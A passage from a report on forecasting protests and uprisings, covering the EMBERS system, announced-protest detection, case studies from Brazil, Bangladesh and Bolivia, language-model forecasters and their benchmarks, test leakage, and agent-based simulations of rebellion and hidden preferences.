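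Each matched alert received up to one point each for date, place, type of protest and group:

quality score = date + place + type + group

The date score falls by one-seventh for each day of error. The Quito alert was two days off, so it scored 5/7, or 0.71, for the date, and about 3.7 out of 4 in total if everything else was right.

EMBERS combined five models. The table gives their quality scores for one month.

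| Model | Information | Method | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, Twitter, Facebook | Looks for announcements that mention a future date | 2.76 |
| Volume | Tweets, news, exchange rates, event data, use of the anonymity network Tor | Regression on daily counts, including counts of protest-related words | 2.88 |
| Query expansion | Tweets | Starts from words such as "protest" and adds others that appear with them | 2.97 |
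| Cascades | Tweets | Measures how far messages on a topic spread from user to user | 3.0 |
| Baseline | MITRE's list of past protests | Repeats combinations of place, type, group and weekday that occurred at least twice in three months | 3.0 |

The cascades model resembles Granovetter's theory, but it measures how posts spread among followers. A cascade grew when a user's follower posted on the same topic soon after the user did, then a follower of that follower did, and so on. Posting is much easier and safer than facing the police, so a large cascade doesn't show that many people have low thresholds for protest. In the month shown in the table, the model produced alerts only for Argentina and Venezuela.

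Together, the five models achieved a quality score of 3.11, with a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.82 and an average lead time of 8.88 days. These are good scores for forecasts that name a day and a city, but the baseline model, which used only data on recent protests, reached 3.0 on its own. The team had also set the baseline to issue every alert two weeks ahead, which must have raised the average lead time. Combining the models mainly raised recall, since each produced only a limited number of alerts.

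The matching rules were also lenient. An alert could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the forecast date, though a wrong city lowered its quality score. Where people protest every day, almost any alert will match a protest. In Brazil the system had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.45, so it issued more than two alerts for every protest on the list. In Colombia it issued fewer alerts than there were protests, with a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.94.

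The system's probabilities were less impressive than its alerts. Alerts with higher probabilities came true more often, but the Brier score for the month was about 0.24, worse than the 0.21 from giving every alert a probability of 69%. A forecaster could have chosen 69% only by knowing in advance what share of the month's alerts would come true, but the comparison suggests that the system's probabilities were often too high or too low.

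Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared EMBERS with a model that generated alerts at the same rate as protests had occurred in the previous three months. From September to December 2013, EMBERS scored about 0.7 points higher on quality under the lenient rules and 0.5 points higher under stricter ones. This advantage was clear, but the model it beat scored around 2.5 and was weaker than the baseline model inside EMBERS.

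### Protests announced in advance

EMBERS could forecast many protests because the organisers had announced when and where they would take place. In *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) reviewed 288 protests and found earlier public announcements for 225 of them, or 78%. Of the rest, 49 were clearly spontaneous and 14 were uncertain. The researchers conclude that more than 75% of protests are planned or announced in advance in countries where protest is lawful.

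Organisers have good reason to announce their plans, because a large protest is more likely to succeed and a crowd can't gather at a secret time and place. In Chwe's terms, the announcement also creates common knowledge. A forecaster who reads it gets the same information as everyone else who reads it.

To find announcements automatically, experts first chose some typical phrases, and software used them to learn others, producing 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. The words in a phrase need not be next to each other, so "plan" and "protest" also match "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow". The program then looks for a future date, so "Friday" in a tweet from 10 June 2014 becomes 13 June. This step was right just over 80% of the time.

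Place names caused more trouble. One Venezuelan article about a student march in Caracas also mentioned El Rosal, a district of the city. The software's possible matches included a town called El Rosal in Colombia and one called Venezuela in Cuba. It chose Caracas, but with a confidence of only 0.42.

The table shows how the detector performed in March 2014. An alert now had to be within 300 kilometres of a protest to match it.

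| Source | Precision | Recall | Lead time to news report |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.6 days |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.8 days |
| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.4 days |
| All sources | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.1 days |

The detector's high precision on Twitter came partly from ignoring any tweet with fewer than 20 retweets. Established media carried most of the announcements and carried them earliest. If roughly 78% of that month's protests had been announced, a recall of 0.51 means the detector found about two-thirds of the announcements.

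*From Seasonality to Semantics* cites a study by Weber and colleagues of Twitter in Egypt during the Arab Spring, which tested several possible predictors of protest. The study found significant support for only one, a rise in messages that explicitly anticipated a future protest. It found no such support for the general volume of political activity, which can include complaints from people who never march.

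The 75% figure covers protests of every size, most of them small and routine, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of uprisings are predictable. An announcement gives the date of the first gathering but little indication of how many people will come or what they will do the next day. Nepal's intelligence agency knew the route of the 8 September 2025 march but did not foresee that the government would fall. Where protest is illegal, organisers also have to choose between reaching a large audience and hiding from the police.

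### Brazil in June 2013

Ramakrishnan and colleagues present Brazil as one of EMBERS's successes. In June 2013, protests there against a rise in bus fares grew into nationwide demonstrations about much broader complaints. The researchers report that the system followed the rise in the number of protests quite accurately. They also ran a test that included only protests well above the level of the previous three months. EMBERS beat the model based on past rates by nearly half a quality point in months like June 2013, and did about as well as that model in ordinary months.

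This is the best evidence that reading the news and social media helps when protest suddenly increases. But following a rise is easier than foreseeing it. After the first marches, there were more announcements to find, more tweets to count and a larger number of recent protests for the baseline model to extrapolate from. An analyst receiving more alerts each day would have learned that the movement was growing, which is useful, but might not have known in May that it would begin.

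The planned-protest detector did noticeably worse in Brazil than in the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. Muthiah and colleagues explain that the Brazilian protests were much more spontaneous and that most of the later ones were not planned. The detector therefore worked least well after the movement had broadened beyond bus fares.

EMBERS also had the weakness that Biggs found in event counts, which ignore the size of a protest. An alert for São Paulo was equally correct whether 200 people protested or 200,000.

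### Bangladesh and Bolivia

Siddiqui and Roy used ACLED's daily records from 1 June to 5 August to predict next-day protest during Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Their model explained about 65% of the variance, and its forecasts were off by about eight events a day on average.

The model's leading predictor was recent "excessive force against protesters", ACLED's category for violent attempts to break up a peaceful protest. It accounted for over 91% of the model's total feature importance, a measure of how much each variable improves the predictions. A second algorithm explained only 52% of the variance but also ranked this variable first, followed by earlier protests and deaths.

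A forecaster could not have known that force would increase protest in Bangladesh. Siddiqui and Roy found no significant link between deaths in one of the country's eight divisions and protest there the next day until 16 July, the day of the filmed police killing. After that the link was strong. They estimate that in a division that would otherwise have had four protest events, nine deaths were associated with seven or eight events the next day. Few protesters, if any, had died before 16 July, so a model trained up to that date had almost no data on how Bangladeshis would react to such deaths.

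The 65% is probably also a little too high. Siddiqui and Roy tried several time lags and sets of variables and kept those that predicted the test days best. Choosing the variables by hand raised the score from 61% to 65%. A forecaster in July 2024 would have had to make those choices without seeing the results.

In Bolivia, people block roads so often that the base rate alone gives a fair forecast. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (July 2026) covers six major routes, at least one of which was blocked on about 40% of days. The study's system estimates weekly and yearly patterns, then turns each news headline into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. It averages these lists for each day, giving more weight to headlines about road conflict. A second algorithm combines the seasonal estimate with the news. The test covered 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026, with forecasts one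 to seven days ahead.

| Forecast for the next day | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal patterns only | – | 0.247 |
| Seasonal patterns and news | 0.677 | 0.220 |
| Recent roadblocks and weekly pattern, no news | 0.704 | 0.223 |

Adding news improved the Brier score by 10.9%. However, the seasonal model was a weak starting point. Forecasting a 40% chance of a roadblock every day would have scored 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, slightly better than the seasonal model. The full system improved on that constant forecast by about 8%.

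News alone was nearly useless, with an AUC between 0.44 and 0.51 at most lead times. A standard time-series method using only past roadblocks ranked the next day's risk better than the full system, which included news, because a road that is blocked today will often still be blocked tomorrow. It also ranked days better a week ahead, with an AUC of 0.606 against 0.578. The full system gave more reliable probabilities, especially beyond two days, which matters to a haulage company deciding whether a 60% risk justifies a detour.

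At the alarm threshold that worked best, the system caught 78% of days with roadblocks, and 51% of its alarms were correct. Raising an alarm every day would have been correct about 40% of the time. In a test built around the longest quiet period, 41 days in late 2024, the system put the chance of a roadblock at an average of 48% on days that had one and 40% on days that didn't. The news changed the forecast only modestly, even though the country had hundreds of roadblock days to learn from.

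The Bangladeshi model relied on an uprising already being under way, and the Bolivian one on a history of frequent protest. Neither had to forecast the first large protest in a country where people rarely protest.

### Forecasts on offer in 2026

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST), one of the most prominent public forecasting tools, predicts organised violence but not protests. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province. The forecasts cover the next six four-week periods, and ACLED updates them weekly. CAST uses data on protests, riots and force against protesters only as inputs. ACLED publishes accuracy measures with the forecasts, but these cover only organised violence, so they can't be used to judge how well CAST would predict uprisings. Only users with access can open ACLED's *CAST monthly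 results*, the file that compares past forecasts with observed counts.

ACLED also sells ACLED Trends, which it says can help clients monitor projected shifts in "violent conflict & protest intensity". It describes the projections as highly accurate but gives no error rate on its product page. VIEWS, a system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts armed conflict up to three years ahead, including the number of battle deaths, but does not forecast protests.

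One reason for this focus may be that protest rarely leads to war. Raleigh (2026), ACLED's chief executive, writes in *Raleigh Report* that protests and riots are generally not precursors to larger conflicts because the participants are unlikely recruits. Her team examined more than a million protests and riots from about six years, or over 400 a day worldwide, and found that 88.7% were peaceful protests. Models therefore have plenty of data for predicting the daily number of protests, but only a few dozen examples for predicting which protest will become an uprising.

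Some analysts publish a probability for a particular country. In May 2026 the think-tank RAND used a new AI forecasting system to answer a question about Iran for The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The magazine had asked about a popular uprising, which is a different event, because a regime can also fall to a coup or a foreign army, and an uprising can fail. Nor can a single outcome show whether a 20% forecast was right.

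### What the data leave out

Errors that change with the political situation do more harm than constant ones, which a model can learn to allow for. Suppose the press reports one in five of a country's protests, but after a violent crackdown more journalists arrive and report two in five. The number of reported protests doubles even if the real number hasn't changed. A model would treat this as escalation, and a researcher might conclude that the crackdown caused it.

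The planned-protest detector's coverage varied greatly between countries. In March 2014 it found 69% of the protests on MITRE's list in Venezuela, 6% in Ecuador and 3% in El Salvador. Muthiah and colleagues attribute the low figures to the smaller countries' limited presence on social media. The true gap could be even wider, because MITRE took its list from newspapers. A village protest that no reporter attended is missing from the list, so failing to forecast it doesn't lower a system's score. Twitter data has a similar bias within countries. Only about 5% of tweets carried an exact location, and the people who posted them tended to be richer than average because they owned smartphones.

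Adding sources can correct some of this. ICEWS still took 80% of its data from English-language outlets in about 2015, and its managers planned to reduce that to about half by the end of 2016 to limit Western bias. They also hoped that thousands of sources would dilute propaganda from state media. This should work if the other outlets are free to contradict the government, but adding outlets controlled by the same censor provides little new information.

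Censorship can also cut off the data just as an uprising begins. Bangladesh's government shut down mobile internet during the crackdown, and Siddiqui and Roy found that their model worked best with information two days old, which they attribute to the delay the shutdowns caused. Before an uprising, censorship can lead people to hide their preferences, and software that reads public text has as much trouble detecting these as a pollster who asks direct questions. EMBERS addressed this indirectly by counting how many people were using Tor to conceal their identity, but people use Tor for many reasons.

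Duplicate reports inflate protest counts. Twenty newspapers may print the same agency story about one march, and a program that treats each article separately will record twenty marches. The usual remedy is to merge reports that agree on the place, date and type of event. A strict rule counts one protest twice if two reports disagree about its date, while a loose rule merges separate marches by students and nurses in the same city on the same day. EMBERS needed a similar rule for its own alerts, because several of its models used the same sources. It discarded an alert that matched an earlier one exactly, and treated two alerts as the same if they differed only in their dates and by no more than two days.

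Reports can also arrive too late. An article in the Bolivian data may describe a roadblock that began that morning without warning, so it gives a driver no information about the day ahead. More than 90% of the headlines don't name the road, so the system forecasts only whether a roadblock will occur somewhere on the six routes. All the headlines come from a single news portal, and *From Seasonality to Semantics* acknowledges that the system may reproduce that portal's view of which conflicts matter.

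## Language models as forecasters of unrest

ICEWS and EMBERS reduced news articles to counts before forecasting. A language model can read the articles themselves, and a user can ask it about events that no database records. By late 2026, the best systems built on such models were about as accurate as top human forecasters on general questions about current affairs. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast the onset of mass protest.

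### From a question to a probability

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to forecast events with a language model. Someone writes a question with a deadline, such as whether a certain prime minister will leave office before 1 January. The model writes search queries, and a search tool returns news articles published up to the day of the forecast. Software ranks the articles by relevance. The model reads the most relevant ones, reasons about them in writing and gives a probability.

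The same model can give different answers to the same question, so many systems average several runs. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) averages five. If five runs put the chance of an uprising at 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 20%, the average is 8% and the median is 5%. For a rare event, one outlier can therefore greatly change the average.

Better forecasting systems use more steps. One from the AI company Cassi breaks each question into smaller ones and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning before giving the final probability.

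Lee and colleagues report that models have often given probabilities that contradict each other. For example, a model might give a president a higher chance of falling by June than by December, which is impossible. Newer systems make fewer such mistakes, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

### Level with the best humans on general questions

Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this comparison on two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off political events. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices and ACLED.

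Language models quickly closed the gap with superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reported a Brier score of 0.076 for superforecasters and 0.130 for the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported scores of 0.081 and 0.101 and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems, the best of them Cassi's, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

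Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on the 2026 questions, and it concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable every year. Good Judgment had also pointed out, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), that superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions in April. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too.

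Metaculus, a forecasting website, has professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to show that either team was better, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

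De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they nearly could. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his later view.

These results cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen. A government facing protests may need to answer a conditional question, such as whether the protests will grow if the police open fire. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026.

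Good average scores can also hide repeated errors in one field. Alexander gives the example of AI progress, which leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months. Forecasters who are excellent on most subjects may therefore be poor at predicting abrupt change.

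### Questions about protest

ForecastBench includes questions about protest and political violence, taken from ACLED, but the institute's announcement of parity gives no separate score for them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses two samples of the test from autumn 2025. Each has 100 market questions and 100 dataset questions, and ACLED is only one of five sources for the dataset questions. A sample of that size could easily contain no sudden mobilization. If it included questions about several sudden spikes in protest and none occurred, those questions could reveal false alarms but not a failure to predict uprisings. A system that gave every spike a probability of zero would have a perfect score on them.

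Human forecasters have faced similar questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked, *From 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2023, will ACLED record 9,000 or more protests and riots in Pakistan?* The crowd's final forecast was a 0.85% chance of "yes", and ACLED recorded 6,959. By the end of the year, however, most of the count was already public. The question was also about the amount of protest in a country that has thousands of protests a year.

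Language models are already good at recognising protests in descriptions of past events, which is easier than forecasting them. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had small models sort descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, and the models identified protests almost perfectly. This could improve the event data that other forecasting systems use.

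### Nemkova's test

The most detailed public test of language models on political unrest concerns armed conflict. Nemkova asked two models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, whether deaths in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level during a given 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The data cover 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Nemkova trained a simple regression on the first 60% of each country's months and scored all the forecasters on the remaining 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations.

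She used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A forecaster who always predicted escalation would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 132/660, or 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.4/1.2 = 0.333.

Nemkova also grouped the countries by how many English-language articles appeared for each violent event or protest. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9.

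| Forecaster | Least covered (7 countries) | Middle (11 countries) | Most covered (4 countries) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |

The regression did best overall, although its inputs didn't identify the country. It used only eleven facts about the preceding weeks, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising. GPT-4o did no better than always predicting escalation.

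Both models mostly sorted countries into dangerous and safe ones. Llama predicted escalation in every case from the seven least covered countries, while GPT-4o never predicted it in the four most covered. GPT-4o answered "yes" for all 30 test months in Haiti, Mali, Sudan and Myanmar, and missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia. Giving the same answer every month may correctly identify where violence is likely, but it can't predict when violence will get worse.

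Nemkova then gave the models the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months. Their scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. She concludes that the models did poorly because they fail to interpret the numbers, not because they lack information. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the regression used more recent data, included the number of deaths, and was fitted to 968 earlier cases, whereas the language models had three counts of events and no examples.

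The regression's lead over Llama is also small, at 0.028 F1, and could easily be chance. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), a later study with about half as many escalations, had margins of error on F1 mostly between 0.06 and 0.08.

That study tested the same two models on 310 cases in five countries but gave them much more evidence, including conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two conventional algorithms. Llama scored 0.278 when it answered at once, 0.297 when it reflected freely on its first answer, and 0.379, its best score, when it had to name the reason for its uncertainty and follow an instruction matched to that reason, such as comparing sources that disagreed.

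Even the best version was not much use as a warning system. Escalations made up 21% of the cases, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.347, which is within the best version's margin of error. Its recall rose from 0.385 to 0.677, but its precision works out at only about 26%, so it must have predicted escalation in more than half of all cases. Nemkova and Indukuri are rightly cautious about their comparisons, estimating that with only 65 escalations, one of their key tests had a 7.4% chance of detecting the difference they observed.

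Neither study provides much evidence about the best systems of late 2026, because Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o are old models and, in the first study, had no news to read. The outcome measured was deaths in armed conflict, so a peaceful uprising that brought down a government would not have counted. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of current models on the onset of mass protest, with quiet countries scored separately.

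### When the model already has the answer

A language model tested on a past uprising may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, a problem called leakage. For example, the training data of a model released in 2026 include accounts of how Bangladesh's government fell in 2024, so the model may repeat that outcome when asked for a forecast as of June 2024. Telling the model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent this.

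A model whose training data end before the event can still learn the outcome from a search tool. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Today's search engines might similarly favour old articles about Tunisian street vendors, because they rank pages by what people later found important.

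The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher in 2025 could use this question only because the answer was already "no". Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred this way.

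Questions written after an event can also reveal the outcome through their detail. In August 2025, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether a ban on 26 social media platforms would bring down Nepal's government. A question that detailed exists only because the government fell, so a model could learn to answer "yes" to unusually specific questions without learning to forecast.

*AI forecasting in 2026* shows how hard it is to rule out leakage. It reviews a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it on questions whose outcomes were not yet known, so leakage was impossible, but 64 questions were too few to tell whether the system was better or worse than the market.

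In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prevent leakage through search by using a fixed archive of Reddit posts and letting models read only those written before a date chosen for each question. They tested nine fairly small models, all older than the events, on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Access to the posts improved the Brier scores of eight models.

### Prediction markets as a benchmark

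Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7%. Because traders combine a lot of public information and forecast before the event, the price is a demanding standard for an AI system's forecasts.

ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 did worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Similarly, in 2024, a dummy entrant that repeated the price scored 0.059 on market questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.062. If a model matches superforecasters on these questions, it may therefore be only because both stayed close to the market price.

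The main difficulty with uprisings is that there is usually no prediction market to compare a model's forecasts with. Alexander notes that markets cover only a small selection of questions of general interest. Few people would trade on the stability of a quiet country, and those who did would have little reason to correct a small error. If a contract on an uprising costs 2 cents and the true probability is 1%, a trader who bets against it ties up 98 cents to gain an average of 1 cent. Over a year, a savings account may well pay more. Market prices may therefore not distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, a difference that matters a lot in forecasting rare events.

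### Questions nobody asks

A forecasting system, however intelligent, gives no warning about a country unless someone asks about it. In late 2010, Dunne and Kagan's group was asking about Egypt, but few people outside Tunisia had a reason to ask whether its president would stay in power through the winter.

AI makes this easier to fix because it has made forecasts cheap. Alexander says hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organisation could instead ask an AI system the same question about each of 160 countries every month, producing 1,920 forecasts a year. ForecastBench already generates questions from ACLED automatically.

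A standard question has to define an uprising in advance, and new forms of protest may not fit the definition. When little is happening in a country, a system also has few relevant articles to use and may fall back on the country's reputation, as Llama and GPT-4o did. Most of the 160 answers would be very low, so the useful information would be in differences such as 0.1% versus 1%. Tests on ordinary questions hardly measure whether a system can tell those apart.

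### What published text conceals

Language models learn mostly from what people publish, and under a repressive government people publish their public preferences rather than their private ones. A good model won't treat praise for a dictator as proof of support, since its training data also include writing about propaganda and fear. But if newspapers in two countries praise their rulers equally, the model has little basis for distinguishing the countries, even if one population is much closer to revolt. Exiles and anonymous users write more freely, though they may not be typical of the people who stay silent.

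Kuran warned historians that accounts written after a revolution make it look inevitable. A language model trained on such accounts could overstate how easy discontent is to see beforehand.

Giving a model more text doesn't always improve its forecasts. Ye and colleagues found that Reddit posts improved forecasts about sport and awards, where users discussed relevant facts in detail, but made them worse for entertainment and slightly worse for elections and politics. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, but the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that their song would. Before an uprising, a model may likewise give too much weight to activists who predict every month that the government is about to fall.

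### How many uprisings a fair test needs

On ordinary questions, a few hundred forecasts can reveal a difference in skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that a test needs about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a system whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

These numbers are far too low for uprisings. If an uprising begins in 2% of countries each year, a forecaster who gives every country 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A perfect forecaster would improve on that by only 0.0196, and a realistic one by much less.

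The table below gives rough estimates for 160 countries that together have 3.2 new uprisings in an average year. Each test has about an 80% chance of detecting the skill described, at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the system can do | Uprisings needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all uprisings begin in the tenth of countries it ranks highest | 10 | 3 |
| It also gives those countries 10% and the rest 1.1%, both correctly, and so has a better Brier score than the base rate | 74 | 23 |
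| It catches 65% of uprisings, while an older model with as many alarms catches 50% | 120 | 37 |

The last row assumes that 25% of uprisings are predicted only by the new system and another 10% only by the older model. Researchers could find out fairly soon whether an AI system ranks countries better than chance, as structural models already do, but finding out whether it improves on those models would take decades. Asking for forecasts monthly instead of yearly would produce twelve times as many forecasts but no more uprisings to test them against. The estimates also treat uprisings as independent, so they overstate the evidence that a wave like that of 2011 would provide.

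Researchers can test a structural model on past decades, as Goldstone and colleagues did, but leakage largely prevents this for language models. Researchers can reduce this problem by training models only on old text. Ye and colleagues cite one project that divides its training text by year and another whose training text ends at 1930. A researcher could ask a model trained only on text from before 2011 to forecast unrest in every country that year, then repeat the exercise with later models for later years. Such models would probably be weaker than the best current systems, so a poor result would not show how well those systems can forecast.

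## Simulated societies and the cascades they lack

Real uprisings are so rare that testing a forecasting system can take decades, but a computer can generate thousands of artificial ones in an afternoon. More fundamentally, if protest spreads because people react to each other, as Granovetter argued, then country averages and event counts leave out the interactions that decide the outcome. Researchers can include those interactions by giving simulated people rules for how to respond to each other.

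### Epstein's rebels and police

Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, built a society of roughly 1,100 citizens and a few dozen police officers, who move around a grid of 40 by 40 squares. Some citizens suffer more hardship than others, but all have the same view of the government's legitimacy. A citizen's grievance is

G = H × (1 − L)

where H is hardship and L is legitimacy, both between 0 and 1. Citizens also consider the risk of arrest. They estimate it from the number of police officers (C) and rebels (A) they can see, counting themselves as a rebel:

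P = 1 − e^(−2.3 × C/A)

With one officer for each rebel, the estimated risk is 90%. A citizen rebels if

G − R × P > 0.1

where R is that citizen's dislike of risk, also between 0 and 1. Citizens and officers take turns to move to a random square within view. An officer who can see any rebels arrests one of them, who goes to jail for a random period.

Suppose a citizen's hardship is 0.9 and legitimacy is 0.8, which gives a grievance of 0.18. The citizen's dislike of risk is 0.2. If four officers and no rebels are in view, arrest looks almost certain, and the citizen stays quiet. With 18 other rebels in view, the estimated risk of arrest falls to 38%, and the citizen joins. If two officers walk away, nine other rebels are enough. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold stays fixed during a riot, but here it can change whenever someone moves.

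The simulated society stays fairly calm for long periods and then erupts. An outburst starts when several rebels happen to meet where there are few police. This lowers the risk for everyone nearby, so even mildly aggrieved citizens join in. Epstein counted an outburst whenever more than 50 citizens were rebelling at once. Over 100,000 rounds, the average gap between outbursts was 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 55.

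Gaps of 30 rounds or more between outbursts closely followed an exponential curve, as the times between machine breakdowns often do. After the first 30 calm rounds, the chance of an outburst in the next round was the same whether the calm had lasted 40 rounds or 140. Someone who had recorded every earlier outburst could estimate how often they happen, but couldn't use the length of a calm to predict when the next one would come.

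Epstein found a possible warning sign. He multiplied average grievance by the share of citizens who were quiet and divided by average dislike of risk. This index rose before each outburst, but he doesn't report how often it rose with no outburst following. A forecaster would also need to know people's private grievances to calculate it, and real citizens have reason to hide them.

He also compared a gradual loss of legitimacy with a sudden one. When legitimacy fell from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, no large outburst followed, because the angriest citizens rebelled one at a time and the police arrested them. When it fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in a single step, many citizens rebelled at once and drew in others. An analyst who compared only the final levels of legitimacy would have wrongly expected the uprising in the first society.

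Epstein doesn't measure hardship or legitimacy in any real country, so his model shows how sudden outbursts can arise but can't forecast one. The police in his model never change sides, although defections helped decide the Orange Revolution. A later simulation, *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy*, allows security forces and powerful elites to defect. This is more realistic, but it adds more quantities that nobody has measured.

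### Who can see whom

Two political scientists turned Kuran's theory of hidden preferences into a simulation to find out what makes cascades more or less likely. They had to decide how much each person knows about what everyone else is doing, which Kuran had left open. With some refinements, the theory worked. Cascades were rare, but they spread through most of the population when they occurred.

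The chance of a cascade depended heavily on how far people could see. The range of vision of the early followers, who join soon after the first movers, mattered most. It had considerably more effect than the first movers' influence.

Seeing only a few other people can draw someone into the opposition or hold them back. Suppose that 10% of a population openly opposes the government, and that early followers join once they think at least 20% do. If they know the national figure, they all stay quiet. If each can see only eight randomly chosen people, there is a 19% chance that at least two of them are opponents, so about one early follower in five joins. Conversely, when 60% of the population is in opposition, someone with a 50% threshold who sees only eight people has a 17% chance of seeing too few opponents to join.

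Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, also found that limiting whom people can see can change the outcome. They simulated a norm that a few fanatics support and the vast majority opposes. Support for the norm could spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone was connected to everyone else.

By contrast, Makowsky and Rubin (2011), in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, found that networks with a longer reach made governments more fragile. In 42,000 runs, they gave some of the 1,600 simulated citizens a sudden push to act on their private views. The longer the networks' reach, the smaller the push that could tip the system, and the response came in abrupt jumps. Where power was highly centralised, long reach made change more likely and short reach made it less likely.

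These results conflict less than they seem to, because citizens in Makowsky and Rubin's model always follow eight others. Longer reach lets them pick those eight from as many as 80 people, and they pick the ones whose behaviour is closest to their own private views. They find allies but learn little more about the country as a whole. Social media can help people find allies or show them what the rest of the country is doing, so a forecaster can't tell from the number of internet users alone whether it makes a cascade more likely.

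### Agents that read and talk

In all these simulations, the researcher writes the rules for how people respond to each other. With a language model, the researcher instead describes a person and a situation in words, and the model generates what that person says or does next. Because the model has learned from a huge amount of text by and about people, it might reproduce reactions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

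A good test of simulated agents is whether they can reproduce pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think they are alone. Kuran's theory implies that this state lasts only until people discover how many others agree with them.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, the computer scientist YS (2026) ran this test with eight language models and 100 scenarios, on subjects such as office attendance, student drinking and climate policy. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association is considering a ban on petrol leaf blowers, and its president has publicly praised the idea. In each group of 20 agents, 16 privately opposed the policy and four supported it. The instructions gave each opponent reasons for objecting, an explanation of why others seemed to be in favour, and the goal of fitting in.

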